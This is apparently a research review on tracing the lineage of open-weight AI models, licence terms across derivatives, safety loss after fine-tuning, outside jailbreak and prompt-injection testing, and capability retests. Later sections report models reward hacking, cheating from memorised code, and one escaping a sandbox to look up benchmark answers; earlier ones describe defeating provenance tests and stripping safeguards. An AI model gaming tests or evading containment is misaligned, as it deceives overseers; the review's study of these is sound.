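Researchers can recover some of the missing links from other text on the page. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, did this for all 2,142,823 public repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. Their program first read the parent field and tags, then searched the description for phrases such as "fine-tuned from" and the model's name for endings that indicate a compressed copy. It discarded any name that matched nothing in the full list of models. It also ignored tables of test results,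 which often list rival models rather than parents.

The program found 1,033,781 links. On a sample of 417 repositories, about 94% of the links it reported agreed with GPT-5's reading of the same pages, and it found about 94% of the links that GPT-5 found. But it agreed with GPT-5 on only 69% of the repositories that GPT-5 judged to have no parent. The comparison tests only how well the program reads a page. If an uploader names the wrong parent, both the program and GPT-5 will accept it.

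### Reading lineage from the weights

The weights are harder to misreport. Training starts from random weights, and traces of them survive in the finished model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses those traces to test whether two models began from separate random starting points.

The test relies on the order of a neural network's hidden units, the small calculations whose results the next layer combines. Each layer contains thousands of them. Shuffling the units and moving their connections to match doesn't change the model's output, so their order in any one model is arbitrary and comes from the random values the model had before training. Fine-tuning changes each unit a little but leaves it in place.

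To compare models A and B, a tester measures how closely A's units resemble B's, position by position. The tester then shuffles A's units and measures again, say 99 times. If the two models are unrelated, A's original order should match B no better than a shuffled one, and it will rank first out of 100 only about once in 100 tries. If A and B share an ancestor, the original order should win easily. With *T* shuffles, of which *k* match B at least as well as the original order does, the p-value is

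(1 + *k*) / (1 + *T*).

The p-value is the probability that unrelated models would produce a match this good by chance. With 99 shuffles it cannot fall below 0.01, and reaching one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a faster version that pairs each unit in A with the most similar unit in B and checks whether the pairs fall in the original order. This can give extremely small p-values from a single comparison.

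The tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairings of 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. They still worked on a model that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in Llama 2's original training. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2.

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't affect performance, or by changing the model's architecture. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust test that matches units in the two models by how they respond to the same inputs, then compares them. It still worked after units were shuffled or whole layers were retrained. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. However, its result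 is no longer an exact probability. It behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs, but that is too few to tell how often the test would go wrong in millions of comparisons.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes another weight-based score that also recognised descendants after fine-tuning, compression and the removal of some weights. The paper warns that a matching score does not prove where a model came from, and recommends checking it against release records and having a person review it.

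Neither method treats a distilled model as a descendant. Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers, so the new model may acquire many of the same abilities without inheriting any weights. Excluding distilled models may be right for a copyright dispute, but someone tracking a dangerous ability could miss models that have it.

### From pairs to family trees

A test of independence shows that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, reconstructed model family trees from weights alone. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a parent and child should be closer together than distantly related models. Their method connects all the models in the tree with the smallest total distance, then uses other properties of the weights to decide which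 model in each linked pair is the parent.

Merges do not fit such a tree, because each model in it has one parent. *modelDNA* addresses this by estimating how much each parent contributed. Suppose a particular weight is 0.2 in one parent, 0.6 in the other and 0.3 in the merged model. If the merged model is a weighted average of the two, the first parent's share *a* must satisfy

0.2*a* + 0.6(1 − *a*) = 0.3,

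which gives *a* = 0.75. One weight could mislead, so the method finds the shares that best fit many weights at once. The researchers checked it against merges whose makers had published the recipe. It does depend on having the right candidate parents to compare.

All these methods require the suspect model's weights. If a company offers a model only as a service, an outsider can instead send it questions and compare its answers with those of a possible parent. Answers vary with the prompt and the service's setup, so *Stemma* (2026) reduces them to a fixed set of choices and looks for inherited patterns. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for traces of the order in which the original model read its training data. That test requires a lot of resources and knowledge of the training order, which developers rarely disclose.

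To test lineage methods, researchers need models whose parents are known, and they usually rely on uploaders to declare them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used only models that named their parent. Methods that do well on these models may not do as well on models whose makers want to hide their origin.

### Watermarks

Casper and colleagues describe several ways a developer can mark a model before release to make tracing easier. One is to add a statistical pattern to the text as the model generates it. The software that picks each word creates this pattern, so anyone running the model privately can remove it by switching to other software. Other watermarks are in the weights. The developer can train the model to give a distinctive answer to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern of noise directly to the weights.

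Casper and colleagues report that ordinary modifications, including quantization, fine-tuning, merging and pruning, can make current watermarks for generated content undetectable. Some marks in the weights are more durable, but distillation or a combination of changes can still remove them. A stronger mark is harder to erase but more likely to affect the model's behaviour or to be noticed. Researchers also lack a standard test of how well watermarks survive common sequences of changes, such as compression followed by more training.

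Developers also have to add a watermark before release, because nobody can add one to copies already in circulation. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of 16 models and found no mention of a watermark. Inferring a copy's origin from its weights needs no preparation by the developer, so it is the only option for most existing models.

### Comparing a million models

Testing one pair of models takes little compute, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. A collection of *n* models contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so one million models form about 500 billion pairs. If each comparison took a thousandth of a second, a single processor would need almost 16 years to test them all.

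Comparing each model only with known base models is far quicker. With 500 bases, one million models require 5 × 10⁸ comparisons, a thousandth as many, and the same processor would finish in six days. A new upload would need 500 comparisons instead of a million.

The shortcut should cover most derivatives, because people mostly build on a few base models. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of fine-tuned ones. They missed some fine-tuned models because they identified them by tags and names, but the concentration is so strong that a list of 500 base models would probably still cover the great majority.

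The shortcut identifies a model's family but not its immediate parent. A copy of an uncensored Qwen derivative would be identified only as a descendant of Qwen. Finding its parent requires comparing it with its relatives, and Qwen's 170,000 derivatives alone form more than 14 billion pairs. The shortcut also misses any family whose base model is not on the list.

Comparing models also means downloading them. *modelDNA* avoids most of this by reading only 100 to 300 megabytes from a model with seven billion weights, about 1% to 2% of the file at the usual precision. It samples the same positions in every model, so it can reuse the samples in later comparisons. For a million models of that size, the samples would still total 100 to 300 terabytes.

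False alarms may be a more serious problem than computing time. Almost all of the 5 × 10⁸ comparisons would involve unrelated models, and at the common threshold of p < 0.01, about five million of them would look related by chance. To expect fewer than one false match, a tester would need a threshold below about two in a billion. The fast version of Zhu and colleagues' exact test can produce p-values that small, but an uploader can defeat it by shuffling. The sturdier test has no proven error rate at that level. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake a lineage tool can make, which is a reason to use mass comparisons to pick out suspects and then examine those individually.

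### Whether licence terms survive

Some developers attach conditions to their models, such as a ban on use for surveillance or malware. A modified copy inherits the original's abilities because they are in the weights, but the conditions remain visible only if each person who republishes the model restates them.

Xu and colleagues started from 1,916 models that carried ethical-use restrictions and had no parent models, and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. The share of descendants with visible restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about a fifth would still show them after three steps, and under 3% after seven.

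The researchers also asked whether an outsider could tell from public information which licence terms apply to a descendant. They counted a model as undecidable if licence information was missing for it or an ancestor, or if a merge had combined conflicting terms that could not be resolved from the public record. By the seventh step, only 9% of models were decidable. Xu and colleagues call this point the "governance horizon", the depth at which at least 80% of descendants can no longer be audited.

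Although the horizon is seven steps, much of the loss occurs at the first, where only 38% of direct descendants were decidable. Most derivatives are within a few steps of their source. The decidable share rose above half at some of the next few steps before falling again, so the decline is less smooth than the word "horizon" suggests.

The original terms of an undecidable model may still legally bind its users, even if they cannot find those terms. Xu and colleagues measured what the public record shows and did not assess how a court would rule.

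They also simulated Hugging Face filling in missing licences. Copying terms from ancestors did not extend the horizon until the platform had treated more than half of the affected models, because many families have no ancestor with known terms. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better, extending the average horizon to about 20 steps when the platform treated 75% of them. But the simulation assigned restrictive terms wherever no ancestor had any on record, so a model's status could be determined but might be wrong.

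Many popular models have no restrictions to pass on to modified copies. Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Of these, 85.0% stated a licence but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Most had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which grants such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses may have no legal force. Alibaba has published such a list for Qwen, but Qwen's model pages and licences do not mention it.

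Users also ignore existing licence terms. Lin and colleagues traced 52 web applications to 98 open uncensored models and found that at least a quarter of those models were being used in breach of their licences.

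## Testing modified copies and their safeguards

After finding a model's derivatives, researchers still have to test them, because a derivative can behave quite differently from the model it came from.

### Why the original's results do not carry over

A safety test measures one set of weights under one set of conditions. Refusals come from the same weights as recipes and computer code, not from a separate component, so training that changes one behaviour can change the others. For example, fine-tuning a model on customer-service conversations adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely, but does not reward the model for still refusing to write malware. If an adjustment improves the customer-service answers but weakens refusals, the training will make it anyway.

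Compression also changes the weights, by rounding them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments suggesting that storing weights at 2 bits makes a model more vulnerable than storing them at 4 or 8. Even an exact copy can behave differently if the software that runs it leaves out the developer's system prompt or picks words more randomly.

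Safeguards weaken most when people deliberately train a model on harmful examples. In one experiment that Fraser and colleagues describe, chat models refused every unsafe instruction before this training and about 1% of them afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmless data usually weakens safeguards less, but it is routine, and the people who do it rarely expect any damage.

### Safety loss after harmless training

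Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, fine-tuned two small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral's Mistral-7B-v0.3. They used 14,624 examples from each of two public collections of everyday questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, with no safety-related questions. Each run made five passes through the data, and the researchers saved a copy of the model after each pass. They repeated each run with five random seeds, numbers that control the chance elements of training. Including a follow-up experiment, they produced 150 copies.

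They tested the copies on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. A language model judged whether each answer fulfilled the request, and each copy's harmfulness score was the share of requests it fulfilled. For both models and both datasets, the fine-tuned copies scored substantially higher than the originals.

The scores were also unstable. After four passes through Dolly, copies of Llama that differed only in their random seed scored from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. Repeated tests of the same copy gave different results too. Given the same request for abuse about Asian students twice, one copy produced a rebuke the first time and the abuse the second. A developer who tests two fine-tuning methods once each could therefore conclude that one is safer when the difference is due to chance.

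The follow-up experiment tested whether the new material or the training process itself caused the loss. The researchers had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers. This left the model much less harmful than training on the human-written answers did, and one pass through the Dolly questions even made it slightly safer. The new material therefore seems to cause most of the loss. Earlier work that Fraser and colleagues cite found that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics tended to cause the most damage.

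Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, meaning trained to answer requests, but they link to the versions that Meta and Mistral published without that training. If they used those versions, part of the increase could come from models learning to answer requests at all, rather than losing their tendency to refuse. The general finding does not depend on this experiment, because other researchers found similar losses in Llama-2-7b-Chat, which did have safety training, after fine-tuning it on Alpaca and Dolly or on school mathematics.

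Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned a closed model, GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's own service, and its harmfulness score fell. They suspect that OpenAI adds protections during or after fine-tuning. An open-weight developer cannot add such protections when people fine-tune the model on their own machines.

### Derivatives already in circulation

The researchers in those experiments made the modified copies themselves, whereas Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested copies that other people had published. They scored derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 15 public benchmarks. The table shows how many points each derivative gained or lost relative to the original. A minus sign always means a worse result.

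| Derivative | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From Llama** | | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
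| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| **From Qwen** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Han and Takahashi report that the Llama group lost 4.9 points on average in resisting harmful requests. But they count Llama-3.2-1B as a derivative, even though it is the base model from before Meta's instruction training. Without it, the average loss falls to about 3.1 points overall and from 4.8 points to 0.6 on cyber misuse. The Qwen group's resistance to harmful requests did not fall on average, though the group became much more likely to refuse harmless ones. Qwen3-1.7B-FC improved most at resisting harmful requests but also became the worst at answering harmless ones, so it may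 just be refusing more requests of both kinds.

The variation between models matters more than the averages. Aegis-SFT-DPO and Sushi-Coder each lost more than 13 points, while several others barely changed. A tester could not have predicted from the names which models to worry about. The model with "abliterated" in its name lost only 1.9 points, even though the term refers to a technique for removing refusals. The technique may have worked poorly, or the small original model may already have complied with many of the requests.

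Han and Takahashi also looked for warning signs inside the networks by identifying the pattern of internal activity linked to refusing and measuring how far it had shifted in each derivative. The shift was only weakly related to the change in test scores. In Sushi-Coder the pattern had hardly moved, although that model had one of the largest drops in test scores, so inspecting the weights this way cannot yet replace asking the model questions.

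The same internal pattern can help repair a derivative. Han and Takahashi extracted it from each original and turned it into a small add-on that strengthens refusals. A deployer can load the add-on onto any derivative of that original, but it protects only people who choose to use it. The Llama group gained about 8.5 points on average in resisting harmful requests, more than it had lost. The Qwen models also became safer, but they lost more usefulness than the Llama models did.

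Sokhansanj tested 20 models and reported that the deliberately uncensored derivatives complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Neither Sokhansanj nor Han and Takahashi chose models at random. Han and Takahashi looked for well-documented derivatives of varied types, so their results show that large losses occur but not how often.

### Choosing which copies to test

Finding out how often this happens requires a random sample, because testing every copy is impractical. Just installing 400 models would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each, the estimate Lin and colleagues used.

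The size of the sample depends on the question. Suppose a tester wants to know whether any copies have a rare trait, such as a backdoor. If 1% of copies have it, a randomly chosen copy lacks it with probability 0.99, and 300 randomly chosen copies all lack it with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A random sample of 300 therefore misses the trait about 5% of the time, assuming the test always detects it. If the test detects only half of the affected copies, the chance of finding none rises to 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%.

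A tester may instead want to know what share of copies fail a safety test. With *n* randomly chosen copies, the margin of error at 95% confidence is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

For a sample of 400 copies, the margin of error is 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. The total number of copies hardly affects this, so a sample of 400 is about as informative for Qwen's 170,000 derivatives as for the 12,360 repositories in 10a Labs' census.

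A simple random sample would contain few of the rarer kinds of derivative, however. Imagine a family in which 60% of derivatives are compressed copies, 30% are fine-tuned models, 8% are merges and 2% are uncensored models. A random 400 would include about eight uncensored models, too few to learn much about them. The tester could take 100 of each kind instead. If 5% of the compressed copies fail, 20% of the fine-tuned models, 30% of the merges and 90% of the uncensored models, the estimate for the whole family is

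0.60 × 5% + 0.30 × 20% + 0.08 × 30% + 0.02 × 90% = 13.2%,

with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Without the weighting, the same 400 results would suggest that 36% of the family fails.

Even a correct share of copies is a poor guide to use, because people download a few copies far more than the rest. A sensible programme would always test the most downloaded copies, say the top 100, report them separately, and draw the random sample from the remainder. Download counts are a crude measure of use, but they are available for every copy.

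Each selected copy and the original would then take the same short test under the same settings, with perhaps 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones on similar subjects. With 50 requests, a copy's compliance rate can be measured only to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to detect a copy that now complies with most of the harmful requests the original refused. A difference of a few points would be hard to interpret even in a longer test, because Fraser and colleagues found that results vary between random seeds.

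Testers should spend most of their effort on the outliers. They could run these copies through a full benchmark several times, grade how useful the harmful answers are, and measure dangerous abilities directly. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at all the generation settings open to users, because the Llama copies were slightly more harmful, on average, when the software chose words more randomly. Testers should also run the full benchmark on some copies that passed the short test, to estimate how many problems the short test missed.

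### Four outside testers

The best-known outside tests of safeguards cover models as their developers published them and include few or no versions modified by third parties. Four of these tests show how much the results depend on test design.

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, a networking and security company, in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. *The Safety Divide*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, covers antisemitic and dangerous requests. The AI safety company Gray Swan has launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of open and closed models, according to iAfrica.

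| Tester | Design | Main result | Weights or hosted service | Funding and interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology | GLM-5.2 refused none of them | Not stated | Nonprofit, funding not stated; opposes open release of dangerous capabilities |
| Cisco | Eight models, 1,024 single prompts each, plus adaptive conversations | Attacks succeeded 13% of the time with single prompts and 64% in conversations, on average | Either; not specified by model | Ran the study with its own commercial testing product |
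| ADL | 17 open-weight models, ten prompts, ten runs of each | Harmful content in 68% of answers about untraceable guns and silencers | "The API of each model" | ADL's own research centre; campaigns for stricter controls |
| Gray Swan | 17 benchmarks, including cheating on tasks and resisting hidden instructions | Hidden instructions succeeded 2.3% to 94.3% of the time, depending on the model | Not stated for open-weight models | Says it funds its public tests itself; sells testing and safety training |

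The meaning of a test result depends on whether the tester ran the weights or used a hosted service, which can add filters that people running the weights themselves don't have. If SaferAI used Z.AI's service, the absence of refusals would mean that Z.AI's own protections did not block the requests either, but if it ran the weights, those protections were not tested. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, avoids this ambiguity by specifying that the company tested a self-hosted copy.

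SaferAI used Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, for comparison, but Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The refusals are strong evidence that the models differ in how readily they help, but they also prevented SaferAI from measuring Claude's capability on the full benchmark.

Cisco's main finding is that a model's resistance to a single harmful prompt is a poor predictor of its resistance to a persistent user. In the multi-turn tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo played the attacker and adapted its approach to each answer, usually over five to ten turns. Attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B succeeded with 12.7% of single prompts and in 86.2% of conversations. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 6.4% and 39.7%. Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures give a range of about 1.7 to 8.5 times.

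Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models largely to developers' priorities, and praise Google's Gemma 3, against which attacks succeeded in only 25.9% of conversations. But they tested the version with one billion weights, while the Llama model in the comparison had 70 billion. A model that small may lack the ability to produce some harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by 2025, judged whether the attacks had succeeded, and the researchers warn that it may have counted some failures as successes and some successes as failures. Their central advice, to add outside safeguards, would benefit Cisco, which sells them. The large average increase is still plausible, but the ranking of individual models is less reliable.

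ADL and Cisco got opposite results for Gemma-3. In ADL's tests, Gemma-3 scored 57 out of 100, the lowest of the 17 models, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84, the highest of those ADL ranked. Cisco found Gemma-3 the most resistant in conversations and Phi-4 the fourth most resistant. The two groups measured different things and may also have used different sizes of Gemma.

ADL calculated each score from three rates: how often a model refused (*R*), how often it used evasive phrases such as "for educational purposes only" before answering (*E*), and how often its answer contained harmful content (*H*). With weights *w*ᵣ and *w*ₑ for refusals and evasion, the formula is

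score = *w*ᵣ*R* + *w*ₑ(1 − *E*) + (1 − *w*ᵣ − *w*ₑ)(1 − *H*).

A model that refuses everything has *R* = 1, *E* = 0 and *H* = 0, so it gets a perfect score however these are weighted. gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 because it refused nearly every request. ADL treated it as an outlier and left it out of most results. The score also favored refusals among closed models. GPT-5 scored 75 and the older GPT-4o scored 94, partly because OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would refuse.

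A program scored the answers by searching for refusal phrases and for words such as "bomb" or "weapon", which could also appear in a warning. ADL reviewed some answers by hand but acknowledges that it may have misclassified others. It calls the work an exploratory case study, and ten prompts are too few to support a general ranking. The study does show that ordinary wording can get dangerous help from popular models. When asked for the synagogues in an Ohio city and the gun shops nearest to them, the models gave harmful content in 44% of their answers, although many of the addresses were wrong.

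ADL's reference to an "API" also does not show where the models ran. ADL gives several model names in the form "Deepseek-r1:1.5b", the format Ollama uses for models it runs on personal computers. Ollama provides an API on the user's own machine, so ADL may well have tested local copies of the weights.

Gray Swan's tracker, the broadest of the four, does not show closed models consistently doing better than open ones. The closed models Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon best resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. Within 15 attacks, attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. But two closed models were among the worst for reward hacking,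 where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. xAI's Grok 4.7 did this 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The limit of 15 attacks also affects the reported success rate. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of 15 succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵, so a result of 94.3% corresponds to about 17% per attack. A tester who tried each attack once could report 17% for the same model for which Gray Swan reports 94.3%.

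Gray Swan has commercial ties to the field it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises evaluations for leading developers and training that makes safeguards harder to remove from open-weight models. Gray Swan also developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's model then came last on prompt injection, which is some reassurance that the partnership did not lead Gray Swan to favour NVIDIA in the ranking.

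### What refusal rates leave out

A refusal rate counts all answers that aren't refusals the same, however harmful they are. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use against a relative at Easter dinner. The Llama copy produced a confused remark about the economy, and the Mistral copy produced a list of crude insults. SORRY-Bench's judge marked both as fulfilling the request, but a separate tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 gave them 0.04 and 0.90 respectively. The difference matters more for dangerous subjects, because an answer about explosives may be wrong, incomplete or no better than a web search, and a refusal rate still counts it the same as working instructions.

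Some newer tests grade the content of answers. Scale AI's *Fortress* contains just over 1,000 harmful prompts that experts wrote about weapons, terrorism and crime. A panel of language models marks each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. Every harmful prompt also has a harmless counterpart, so a model that refuses everything scores well on risk but badly on over-refusal, a distinction ADL's formula could not make.

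Better grading would still not show what a model can do once someone removes its safeguards. OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss had already shown how much the published and retrained versions can differ. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, a closed-model competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, found a similar pattern. GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's own models when tested as published, but only 6% of the time once its safeguards were removed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

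An open-weight model's refusal rate mainly shows what ordinary users will encounter, which is useful to a business choosing a model for a customer-service assistant. It is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, because refusal training is so easy to undo. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) offers tools for testing open-weight models with their safeguards removed. Such tests could show whether a modified copy has gained dangerous abilities or only become more compliant.

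### Safety documentation for derivatives

A person deploying a derivative rarely has the means to run all these tests, so they depend on what its maker wrote. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card, and about three-quarters of the 500 had some safety-specific information. Much of that information was general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of what anyone had tested. Popular models were no better documented than others.

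Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for models on hosting platforms, designed for files that people will modify and republish several times. It would list the models a derivative came from, any models whose answers it was trained on, and the source of its safety training. It would also describe how the model behaved under realistic misuse, such as role-play or gradually escalating conversations, and where it failed. Benchmark scores would be optional, because Chae and colleagues think the scores mean little unless readers know which other systems shaped the model.

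Chae and colleagues respond to several objections, including that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often burden the people who write them without helping the people who read them. They answer that the card's readers are technically skilled and that the card should stay short. This addresses the usefulness to readers better than the burden on writers. A hobbyist who publishes a merge for fun may not know how to test it, and an account that republishes thousands of models could complete that many cards only by automating them.

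Another objection is that people will report selectively, or fill in a card to look responsible without making anything safer. Chae and colleagues accept this and suggest outside audits, community testing and checks by the hosting platform. Selective reporting may be less of a problem for openly uncensored models, whose makers advertise the missing safeguards. Cards would be least reliable for safeguards lost by accident, because the maker would not know about the loss without testing for it.

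Critics also doubt that anyone could enforce the terms accompanying the cards across many countries and against people who are hard to identify. Chae and colleagues would rely partly on reputation and on platforms removing models linked to repeated misuse. Some researchers fear new restrictions, but Chae and colleagues reply that disclosure imposes little burden and that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty. Current law does not fill the gap. In the European Union, models under free and open-source licences are generally exempt from the duty to give downstream companies technical documentation, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. A 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues for obligations that extend along the supply chain to the companies that run models for others.

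Cards would also have to stay with a model when someone republishes it, or safety information could disappear as quickly as the ethical-use restrictions that Xu and colleagues traced. Chae and colleagues suggest machine-readable cards with cryptographic signatures, which platforms would copy automatically from each model to its derivatives. A signature can prove who wrote a card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the card is accurate. Automatic copying is also risky, because a derivative's card could show its parent's good safety results after the derivative has lost the behaviour they measured. A copied card would need to mark every inherited result as untested until someone repeats the test on the new weights.

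## Retesting the same weights as methods improve

Test results for an open-weight model can go out of date even if nobody modifies it, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from the same weights.

### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A capability test shows the least a model can do. A model that completes a simulated attack is capable of it, but one that fails may lack the ability, or its testers may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. If the same weights score higher a year later, the first testers did not necessarily make a mistake.

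This holds only if the successes were genuine. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code for GLM-5.3 to find. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory. Sometimes the reconstruction only supported what the model had already found, so memory does not account for all of those successes. But remembering the original code helps only to find changes made to it, so it would not reveal a flaw that had been there all along.

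Some models also cheat, so a retest with better checks can lower a score as well as raise it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The following month, the US firm Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, the model could still send requests out and looked up the benchmark's answers.

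### What gets more out of released weights

A better prompt alone can raise a model's score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems with a prompt that Z.ai had published. The prompt told the model to write an explanation, a short final answer and its confidence in that answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt. The prompt gave no help with the mathematics, so part of the gain may have come from answers that were easier to mark.

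More computing also helps, especially on long tasks. Until late 2025 it rarely made much difference in cyber tests, because models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from a failed step. Working with Irregular, AISI then found that recent models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A later AISI study extended the tests to software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare, and again found that fixed budgets can understate what models can do. However, The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* names only closed models.

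Z.ai reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed 29 tasks on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with a two-hour budget and 39 with a six-hour budget, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The budgets account for each model's speed, so they are not clock hours. Tripling the budget produced about a third more successes from the same weights.

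Combining models can also improve results. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 on ten simulated break-ins. V4 Pro was weaker overall, but it approached the scenarios differently, so the two models together could achieve more than either alone. For example, if one model solves five of ten tasks and another solves four, including two that the first could not, someone who tries both solves seven. Part of such a gain may come from making more attempts, so a fair comparison would give the stronger model the same total computing as the pair.

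Further training changes the weights, but it starts from a file that anyone can download. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built by training GLM-5.2's base model further, completed 105 ExploitGym tasks with the two-hour budget. The extra training added 76 tasks, while tripling GLM-5.2's budget had added ten. A retest that varies only the prompts and the amount of computing could therefore miss most of what a well-funded team could achieve.

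Removing hazardous material before training may not prevent this. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective in open-weight protein models but might not withstand fine-tuning.

### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on short tasks and on longer simulated attacks.

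Each of the 70 short tasks tested a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. AISI rated 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

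GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task. A larger token budget may raise every model's score, but here it did not change the estimated lag.

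For the longer test, AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Its final result was about the same as that of Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

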